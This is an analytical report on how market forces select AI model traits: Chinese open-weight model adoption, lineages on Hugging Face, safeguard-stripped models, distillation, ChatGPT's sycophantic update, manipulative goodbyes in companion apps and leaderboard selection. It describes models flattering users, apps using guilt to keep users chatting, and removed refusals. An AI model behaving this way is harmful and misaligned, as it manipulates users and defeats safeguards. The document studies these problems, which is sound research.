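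### Why three American companies chose Chinese models

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) spent seven months investigating why American companies use open-weight models from China. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The inquiry was hardly neutral, since one of the two chairmen was already saying when it opened in April that the companies' choices threatened critical infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. But the companies' accounts of their own decisions are useful even to readers who reject the committees' conclusions.

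Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises what the companies disclosed. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's main model, on a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the base model.

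DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing. This shows that it tried many models, but not that it depends on them, since its total spending could have been as little as $125,000. Airbnb told CNBC that its AI ran mostly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones was limited (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*).

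*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies said they choose models by performance, cost, latency (the delay before an answer) and flexibility. Flexibility mostly means that a company can retrain an open-weight model on its own data.

At the extreme, American models can cost 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, an employee of OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models, put the saving from Chinese models at 60 to 90 percent, which would make American models 2.5 to 10 times as expensive. Prices per token can also overstate the saving, because a weaker model may need more tokens or several attempts to finish the same job. Still, the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek, and its chief executive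 says this saves millions.

Safety is not one of the four criteria. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, says that companies ignore safety to save money. DoorDash, however, says it treats everything a model produces as untrusted and surrounds the model with overlapping guardrails, Uren reports. This may protect DoorDash's customers well, but a company that supplies its own safeguards has less reason to pay for a careful model. Even responsible buyers may therefore select only weakly for careful models.

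Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer for the models, whereas Model B's maker in the earlier example used its sales to fund the next version. The House committees say that Chinese developers bear heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing, and that China's government wants its open models to gain international influence. American users may therefore affect the next generation mainly by making a model popular, which helps its maker attract support. A purchasing rule that works by withholding money has little effect on a developer that was not being paid. This may change, because some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

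### How large the segment is

OpenRouter's records are the most widely cited evidence of use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the service. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the service's tokens. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 percent over the year, rising from as little as 1.2 percent at the start to nearly 30 percent in some weeks.

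The Chinese share has kept rising. The Decoder reported in July that it had exceeded 30 percent every week since 8 February 2026, peaking at 46 percent. Among American companies, it was about 60 percent in July, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). Uren reports that 60 percent of American tokens in August went to open-weight models of any origin, most of them Chinese.

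According to one estimate in eWeek, Chinese models' share of American companies' use of OpenRouter rose from less than 10 percent to 63 percent in a year. These companies' use of Chinese models therefore grew at least 15-fold relative to their use of all other models there. A rule that gave safer models an advantage of 20 percent a year, as assumed in the two-model market described earlier, would barely have slowed this shift. However, much of the growth came from new and better models rather than from selection among existing ones.

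The House committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run open-weight models on their own or rented servers. Airbnb's two systems, for example, do about 330,000 jobs a day, and work of this kind normally does not appear in OpenRouter's billing records.

OpenRouter's data are also biased in the other direction. The service attracts customers who want to switch easily between models, many of them to save money, and its data also leave out customers such as a bank with a direct OpenAI contract. The Chinese share of all American AI use could therefore be well below 60 percent. Nobody has measured how far the two biases offset each other.

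*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times. The House committees give a lower Chinese share, 41 percent of downloads over the preceding year. The figures may differ because Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and other models that don't produce text.

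Download counts are poor evidence of how much a model is used. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds a download each time, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers adds only one. About three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

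Research papers avoid both problems, though they cover a small and unusual group of users. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen made up half of the open-weight choices in papers that used a single family of models. Qwen appeared in 22 percent of these papers, so open-weight models as a whole must have appeared in about 44 percent.

| Measure | Period | Chinese share | Share of what |
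|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens on OpenRouter, all users | February to July 2026 | 30–46% | All models |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, American companies | July 2026 | About 60% | All models |
| Downloads from Hugging Face | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | Open language models |
| New models built on an existing one | February 2026 | 70% | Open language models |
| Papers using one model family | Published August 2026 | About 27% | All models |

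Developers can keep building on a model after its own use has fallen. Meta's Llama models had 37 percent of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025, and a year later they had dropped out of the monthly top ten, but about a tenth of new modified models still started from Llama. A regulator that tracked only market shares would miss this influence on later models.

### What people use open-weight models for

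Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 52 percent of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter went to roleplay, a category that includes games, creative dialogue and adult content. Programming came second. The figure describes mid-2025 and comes from an automatic classification of about 0.25 percent of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Roleplay's share has probably changed as more companies have adopted Chinese models for programming and customer service.

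Much of the business use is routine work. DoorDash gave lower-level tasks to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, according to Quartz (2026). A marketer at the Chinese developer MiniMax said in WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* that companies want lower costs per token for repetitive tasks.

These uses reward different traits. Someone writing a story with a chatbot wants it to stay in character and will dislike a model that breaks off to refuse. A company that summarises thousands of support calls wants low cost and may check few of the summaries, a situation similar to the token market experiment, where errors carried no penalty. Programmers are more likely to notice mistakes because faulty code fails. Open-weight models therefore do not form one market with one set of rewards.

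### Inheritance among 1.86 million models

Hugging Face also records which model a developer started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to build family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep. Two of the three researchers also worked on the formal model of safety floors.

They treated each model's metadata as its DNA. The metadata is a short structured text that lists details such as the model's licence, languages and task. They converted each text into a list of numbers that gave more weight to rare terms, then measured how similar the lists were. For the family comparison they used only fine-tuned models, which are models that someone has trained further on new data.

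Models from the same family were much more alike than models drawn at random, so at least this kind of trait is inherited. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent (siblings) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random changes would produce the opposite. Suppose a parent has 100 yes-or-no traits and fine-tuning flips ten of them at random in each child. Each child then shares 90 traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about 82. If fine-tuning flips the same ten in every child, siblings share all 100. The observed pattern therefore suggests that developers tend to change models in the same direction.

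Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, 15 percent had different licences, and most changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the terms as well. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain no such conditions. If licences changed at the same rate in every generation, only about half of the models four generations down would still have the original licence.

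A licence is one of the few rules a developer can set that still apply after it loses control of a model's copies. Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could also explain some of the shift to looser licences, since a hobbyist may pick a familiar licence without reading the parent model's. Either way, people who rely on the licence listed on a later copy may never learn of the original restrictions.

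A parent model's card, the page that describes its uses and risks, was also on average about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it. About 30 percent of derivative models had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card can be reasonable if the parent's card is easy to find and still accurate, but fine-tuning can change behaviour that the parent's card describes.

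### What the family trees show about selection

The study shows inheritance and a consistent direction of change, but this is not yet evidence of selection. George Price, a population geneticist, published an equation in 1970 that separates the two. If z is a trait and w is the number of offspring that a parent has, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

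where a bar means an average. The first term is selection, and it is positive if parents with more of the trait have more offspring. The second is the change between parents and their own offspring. Laufer and colleagues' results on licences and documentation concern the second term.

The two terms can cancel out. For example, say five of ten base models have a licence that forbids harmful uses, and each of these has 30 derivatives, while each of the other five has 10. Selection alone would raise the share of models with the restriction from 50 percent of base models to 75 percent of derivatives. But if a third of the derivatives that should inherit the restriction drop it, the share stays at 50 percent. Someone who looked only at differences between base models and their derivatives would conclude that the restriction was disappearing, even though developers strongly preferred the base models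 that had it.

Some of the data needed to estimate the first term exist, because Hugging Face counts each model's downloads and derivatives. A larger gap is that this metadata doesn't show how a model behaves, such as whether it flatters users or warns them about doubtful answers. To find out whether the uncovered segment selects against careful models, researchers would have to run the same tests on parents and derivatives and compare how many descendants the careful and less careful models left. They would also need dated family trees, since a single snapshot misses most models that their owners have deleted.

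### Models whose safeguards people removed

Some changes do concern behaviour. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately modified to stop refusing harmful requests. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people posted 3,471 original models of this kind. Others repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, adding 8,164 copies. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 each month afterwards.

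These numbers are small for a site of this size. The originals would be fewer than two in every thousand of the models that Laufer and colleagues counted, and the site has grown since. The survey counts pages on a website, not how many people use the models. But it does show that derivatives of a model can lose its refusals and keep the rest of the model. For one recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu, the House committees report that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent, according to Bot Mutiny.

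Chinese models are not especially prone to this. About 57 percent of the repositories in the survey descended from Western models and 38 percent from Chinese ones. The Chinese share rose as Qwen became popular, and 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's availability rather than a preference for Chinese models. A rule targeting Chinese models would therefore miss more than half of the repositories.

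The survey also identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used models without safeguards, and classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. The number of applications grew when such models became easier to install, and it followed ease of installation more closely than the number of models available. Convenience seems to strongly affect which of these models spread.

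### How traits cross between segments

Shared base models are the most direct way for one developer's training choices to reach other companies' products. A company that uses Cursor may never have considered a Chinese model, yet Cursor's Composer 2 is built on one from Beijing and passes on what that model learned in training. By February 2026, 69 percent of new derivatives of the models that Lambert and Brand tracked were built on Qwen. A change in how Alibaba trains Qwen could therefore spread to thousands of models whose makers had no part in the decision.

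Ideas also move between open and closed models without anyone copying parameters. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that closed developers often adopt techniques and safety practices from open models, and vice versa. It puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind. A capability developed in the covered part of the market may therefore appear outside it before a regulator finishes writing a rule about it.

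Distillation is the most disputed route. It is often legitimate, and many developers use it to make small versions of their own models. In 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of using it on American models without permission. IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks* reported that a White House memo in April described industrial-scale campaigns to extract American capabilities. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six leading Chinese developers and judged that China's government probably knew. According to the House committees, the developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect the models' answers.

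The committees also allege that the copying does not carry over the original model's safeguards. This is plausible because distillation passes on only what appears in the examples. If a developer asks an American model for thousands of solutions to programming problems, the new model can learn to program from them without being trained on any refusals. A developer that copied ordinary conversations would also copy warnings and refusals, unless it filtered them out. Distillation can therefore copy some of a model's traits without others, whereas the migration formula in the earlier calculation was based on the assumption that whole models move.

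If the allegation is right, rewarding safer models in the part of the market the rules cover will have little effect outside it, while capabilities developed in the covered part will spread. A fair test would compare the copies with models of similar ability trained without distillation. If the copies refused fewer dangerous requests than both the originals and these other models, distillation would be the likely cause. If they refused as often as the other models, the developers' priorities would be a better explanation.

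Unwanted traits can carry over along with useful ones. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. The House committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects. A buyer that tested such a model only on ordinary programming tasks would not notice this. Uren finds the committees' discussion of hidden risks vague and points out that AI systems from any country might have them. That is a fair objection to singling out one country, but it does not help a company that does not know which base model its supplier used.

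### Whether the companies were avoiding rules

The American companies that shifted to Chinese models cited performance, cost, latency and flexibility, and the committees conceded similar reasons in House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). These explanations don't support the view that the shift was regulatory arbitrage, with companies escaping the stricter standards of American AI. No selection rule restricted their choice either. The federal purchasing rules don't apply when Airbnb buys AI for its own customer service, so these companies were already outside the rules before they chose a model.

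Companies under investigation would be unlikely to admit to dodging a rule, so their explanations need to be checked against the price gap between American and Chinese models. The highest estimate mentioned earlier for the AI Act was a 17 percent increase in development costs. A developer that passed all of this on would charge 1.17 times as much as before, whereas American models cost at least 2.5 times as much as Chinese ones by OpenRouter's figures. Compliance costs can explain only a small part of that gap.

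The timing is harder to interpret. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, days before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. But the trend was already under way, and the duties also apply to Chinese developers that serve Europeans. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use of open-weight models jumped when developers released strong new ones such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. This fits the companies' account better than it fits a response to regulation.

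The arbitrage reading is more convincing for people who choose models without safeguards. A closed developer's usage policy is a private rule, and someone can escape it by taking the same forbidden request to a modified open-weight model. Distillation through false accounts is evasion rather than arbitrage, because it breaks the developer's terms of service.

Most of the growth in American companies' use of Chinese models is not leakage, since it would have happened without any rule.

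### Attempts to reach these models

Warnings alone have a poor record of changing what companies buy. The House committees recall that in 2012 another committee called equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE a threat to American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The AI inquiry, which began in April 2026, seems to have had as little immediate effect on the market as a whole. In July, Chinese models still accounted for about 60 percent of the tokens American companies used on OpenRouter.

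The government has gone further with DeepSeek, excluding it from federal civilian agencies' systems under a Department of Homeland Security order made public in October 2026. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models, to federal contract work and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The order probably changes little for DeepSeek, which earns nothing when an agency runs a free copy of its model. The usage figures from July and August are too early to show any effect.

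Extending the ban to contractors would have a larger effect, because a software company with one federal contract might drop Chinese models altogether to avoid running two systems. But like GSA's origin requirements, such a ban would reward models for their country of origin and not for their behaviour.

A ban based on origin also requires buyers to know where a model came from. The committees propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. Such a list would have disclosed at once what Composer 2 was built on, which an outsider had to discover. But someone at every step has to keep the list accurate. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation shrinks from parent model to child, which suggests that voluntary lists would get worse further down a lineage, where buyers need them most. A large customer could counter this by refusing products without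 a list, at least among companies that want its business.

Hosting platforms can act on models that no government buys. Three accounts posted 52 percent of the copies of models without safeguards. One of them, which had posted 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, though it is unclear whether the site or the owner removed them. 10a Labs emphasise that taking down an original doesn't remove the copies in other accounts and on other sites. Platforms also can't delete files from people's computers. But use seems to depend on easy installation, so making these models harder to find could reduce casual use even if determined users still got them.

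Developers can also try to make a safe trait harder to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful topics out of the training data may protect open-weight models better than training them to refuse. Someone who modifies a model can remove its refusals, but if the data was filtered, they must also supply the missing knowledge. Filtering works better for complex abilities, such as helping develop weapons, than for simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

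The most promising of the committees' proposals is a national programme for American open-weight models. It would offer developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities, and lawful access to leading American models for training their own by distillation. The government would also promise to buy some of the resulting models. Unlike a ban, the programme could appeal to companies that no rule covers, because its models would compete on price and performance, which those companies already look for. If the programme supported only models that express uncertainty well, that trait could spread to the systems built on them.

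American open-weight models are currently behind. The best one placed tenth in the ranking the committees used, after six Chinese models. But there is demand for good American models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for models of its size. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached about 17 to 20 times their targets, while some recent Chinese models, including DeepSeek V3.2, fell well below theirs.

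Cursor is the clearest sign so far that political pressure can change a private company's choice of models. It told the committees that it would "explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Cursor has only said it will consider a change, though, and political pressure may not be its only motive. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, develops its own Grok models, so it would have a commercial reason to replace a competitor's model even without political pressure. A similar decision by Airbnb or DoorDash, which have no such models to promote, would be stronger evidence. DoorDash said it could move most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, although replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

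## Evidence from consumer chatbots and companion apps

The companies that adopted Chinese models could test them on their own work and compare prices, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to her sister can't easily test the answer. She judges it mostly by how it feels, and the developer sees whether she clicked thumbs up, how long she stayed and whether she came back. If people rate agreement highly, this market will favour *sycophantic* models, which flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. Government purchasing rules don't cover this market, so any correction has to come from elsewhere.

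### How a flattering update reached ChatGPT

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and withdrew it within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training.

After training a model on example answers, OpenAI has it write new ones, scores them with several reward signals, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

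The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and most signs from a small user trial were good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and released the update.

The release began on Thursday 24 April. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

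User approval therefore favoured the flattering model twice, in training and in the decision to release it. No selection rule stopped the release, and OpenAI reversed it on its own after seeing how people used the model and what they said about it. The reversal was quick for a product with 500 million weekly users, but it depended on the flattery being obvious enough to notice. A smaller increase in flattery might have passed the same tests and remained in the product.

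OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. These are the company's own commitments, and it can change them.

### A model that users would not give up

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day.

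Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in service for about six months after OpenAI first tried to replace it. Market share would have been a poor predictor of its survival, because a small group of paying users who complain loudly can keep a model in service. Some of what these users liked may also outlast the model, since OpenAI said their feedback had influenced the personality of later models, which let users choose a warmer tone.

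Some people preferred GPT-4o for creative work, so not all of this attachment was to flattery. OpenAI also faced pressure in the other direction, as cases linking sycophancy to delusions and deaths led to lawsuits against the company (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Blame The Preferences*). It isn't clear whether the lawsuits hastened the model's retirement.

### How much flattery users want

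Ordinary chatbots were already flattering people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51 percent of cases. The GPT-4o version tested dated from November 2024, months before the withdrawn update, so withdrawing the update only returned flattery to its usual level.

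In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model. Those whose AI endorsed their behaviour rated its answers about 9 percent higher and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also less willing to repair the relationship.

These figures probably overstate what the market rewards. The participants said they would return, but nobody checked whether they did. The other AI was also unusually harsh, so few people would choose to go back to it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper shows that it had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

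*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) offered a fairer choice. In the study, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, without labels and in random order. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to.

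A 55 percent majority for sycophancy doesn't have to produce a sycophantic market, because the other 45 percent would use something else if everybody could choose a style. But a company that runs a trial to pick one default model gives the majority's choice to everyone. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default can't suit all its users and promised them more control. More control would help people who want to be challenged, but it would also let those who want flattery ask for more of it.

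Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some decided alone, others consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot already favoured whatever the person was inclined to do, raising 63 percent more arguments for it than against. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear upward trend in sycophancy over time.

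The studies' findings are compatible if users want some flattery but not an unlimited amount. This would resemble what biologists call stabilising selection, in which individuals with a middling value of a trait do best. Such a preference would explain why OpenAI had to withdraw an extremely flattering version of its chatbot while milder flattery persisted across the industry. The findings may also differ partly because the studies used different tasks, since people probably want more sympathy after a quarrel than when choosing investments.

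If this is right, a consumer market outside the rules will keep pulling chatbots back towards the level of sycophancy users like, rather than making them ever more sycophantic. A developer that made its chatbot much less sycophantic than that to satisfy a rule would lose some customers to rivals the rule doesn't cover.

OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study of 1,364 people suggests that this may not solve the problem. Participants with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it and consistently found it more helpful than others found a neutral one, but their satisfaction with real-life social interactions was slightly lower, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. A developer that measured long-term satisfaction with its chatbot would still favour flattery, because it wouldn't measure the harm to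 users' relationships with other people.

### Whether user ratings cause the flattery

A limit on training signals would work best if sycophancy came mainly from training on people's ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this on three small open models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. After learning from ordinary text and example answers, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

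A ban on training with user ratings might therefore leave most of the sycophancy in place. But these models had 3 to 8 billion parameters and learned from published preference data, not from user ratings from a popular app. Williams and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, showed that repeated training on user ratings can make a model much worse.

User preference can also keep a trait on the market, whatever its source. A company could build two models without using any ratings, test both on its users and release the one they prefer. It would then have selected for flattery without training for it. OpenAI's user trial worked this way, and a rule that covered only training signals would have missed it.

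Such a rule would also miss sycophancy caused by personalisation. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question. This raised inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim, by about 7 percentage points, with no further training. Companies promote memory of past conversations as a useful feature, so competition may also increase sycophancy through personalisation.

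### What companion apps say to people who are leaving

Companion apps usually earn more from users who stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what six of these apps did when a user said goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and counted the replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there.

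PolyBuzz sent such replies in 59 percent of cases, Talkie in 57, Replika in 31, Character.AI in 26.5 and Chai in 13.5, an average of 37.4 percent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, sent none. Advertising alone doesn't explain the differences, because PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads. The audit also can't show whether the companies intended these replies. Several of the apps offer many characters, and clingy ones may simply be popular.

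De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. They varied the companion's reply and measured how long people stayed. In another experiment, 1,137 people read the same kinds of reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to a goodbye | Average further stay | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
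| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |

The paper's headline figure is up to 14 times as much engagement, but even the most effective reply kept people only about 82 seconds longer than a neutral one. Still, the pattern in the table counts against the hope that customers will discipline these apps. Customers disliked the crude tactics and said they might leave, but they hardly objected to the hint, which worked best. An app that kept whatever held users' attention and dropped whatever drove them away would end up using it. People stayed because they were curious, not because they enjoyed the conversation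 more.

### Public votes as a selection environment

Consumers also influence AI models through public rankings. On the website Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. A model that leads another by 17 points should win about 52.4 percent of their contests, based on the formula 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the lead in points. Developers advertise their rankings and pay Arena for detailed results. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) put Arena's annualised revenue at $100 million.

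These votes somewhat favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined 12,759 Arena contests in which the user had made a claim. The more agreeable answer won 28.4 percent of them and the less agreeable one won 19.8 percent, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points. For the same kind of claim, the gap was slightly negative in another dataset, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The preference for agreement seems to depend on who votes and what the site asks them to judge. Agreeable answers on Arena may also come from models that are better in other ways.

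*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the best-known criticism of the site, found that some developers tested many versions of a model privately and could publish the score of the best one. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. To show that luck alone could raise a score, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes in the same rankings.

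LMArena replied that the two scores were within the margin of error and that any developer could test privately. It estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points, an advantage that disappears as new votes arrive. That seems a fair answer to the charge of inflated scores, but even if every score is accurate, private testing lets developers release the version that voters like. LMArena described the tests as a way for companies to learn "what to release publicly".

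By a rough calculation, the best of 27 versions will score about two standard deviations above their average if the scores follow a bell curve. If agreeableness has a correlation of 0.2 with the score, the winner will be about 0.4 standard deviations more agreeable than the average version. These increases would add up if the selection were repeated with each new generation, unless users started to dislike the result.

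Meta's case was more complicated because the company entered one version of Llama 4 in the rankings and released another. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the ranking site said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised for human preference. People who downloaded Llama 4 got the other version, so the votes helped the model's reputation more than they influenced which version spread.

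Arena has since changed its rules. As of April 2026, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and it keeps a public list of retired models. If a company gets an early score for a model and then releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the ranking until voters have evaluated the public version. Companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw them, and Arena publishes no limit on the number.

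Under the rule against switching models, a developer that wants a high score has to release the model that earned it. This makes the ranking more accurate, but it may also give developers more reason to release models that voters like.

### Lawsuits and the sale of Character.AI

Lawsuits can also pressure the makers of companion apps. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Other families sued as well. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases.

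No selection rule required Character.AI to ban minors. California's governor had signed the state's companion chatbot law two weeks before the company announced the ban, but the law wasn't yet in force and it allows companions to talk to minors. The lawsuits the company had faced for a year are a better explanation, though perhaps not the only one. Character.AI also mentioned questions from regulators, and a day before the announcement two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company may have wanted to act before a stricter rule forced it to.

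OpenAI made a smaller change in similar circumstances when it introduced parental controls in September 2025. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company about a month earlier, and neither the California nor the New York law had taken effect yet.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits probably contributed, but the company had also lost its founders to Google and shut out its youngest users, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

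The app will probably outlast the company. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3 percent of investors' earlier valuation of the business. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the service will keep running and user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The sale still needs court approval. TechSpot reported in November that 42 attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

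Liability therefore seems to have removed minors from the app without taking it off the market. A sale of this kind usually frees the buyer from most of the old company's debts and legal claims, although people can sue the new owner for new harm. The buyer could also use the chats to learn what keeps people talking.

Lawsuits also discourage only a narrow range of traits. A family can sue over a death it can connect to a chatbot, but people are unlikely to sue because a companion delayed them for 82 seconds or made them less willing to apologise to a friend. Foreign companies are also harder to sue. Talkie, for instance, comes from the Chinese developer MiniMax, and an American court might struggle to enforce a judgment in China.

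### Where the teenagers went

No public data appear to show how many of the minors who left Character.AI moved to other apps. The app's total number of users doesn't show what people did after leaving.

De Freitas and colleagues' audit found that when users said goodbye, Character.AI tried to keep them from leaving 26.5 percent of the time, compared with an average of 58 percent for PolyBuzz and Talkie. Suppose that the minors who left Character.AI either gave up companion apps or moved to one of those two, and that those who moved chatted as often as before. If more than 46 percent moved, the minors would face more manipulative goodbyes in total than before the ban. Leakage would then exceed 100 percent, which is worse than even the strong claim predicts. If most of them stopped, or moved to a less manipulative app, the ban would have reduced the harm.

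This evidence covers only one kind of behaviour, and the figures date from 2025, but it shows why restricting one company can backfire when its competitors behave worse. A rule that covered every companion app would avoid this problem if someone enforced it against the foreign ones.

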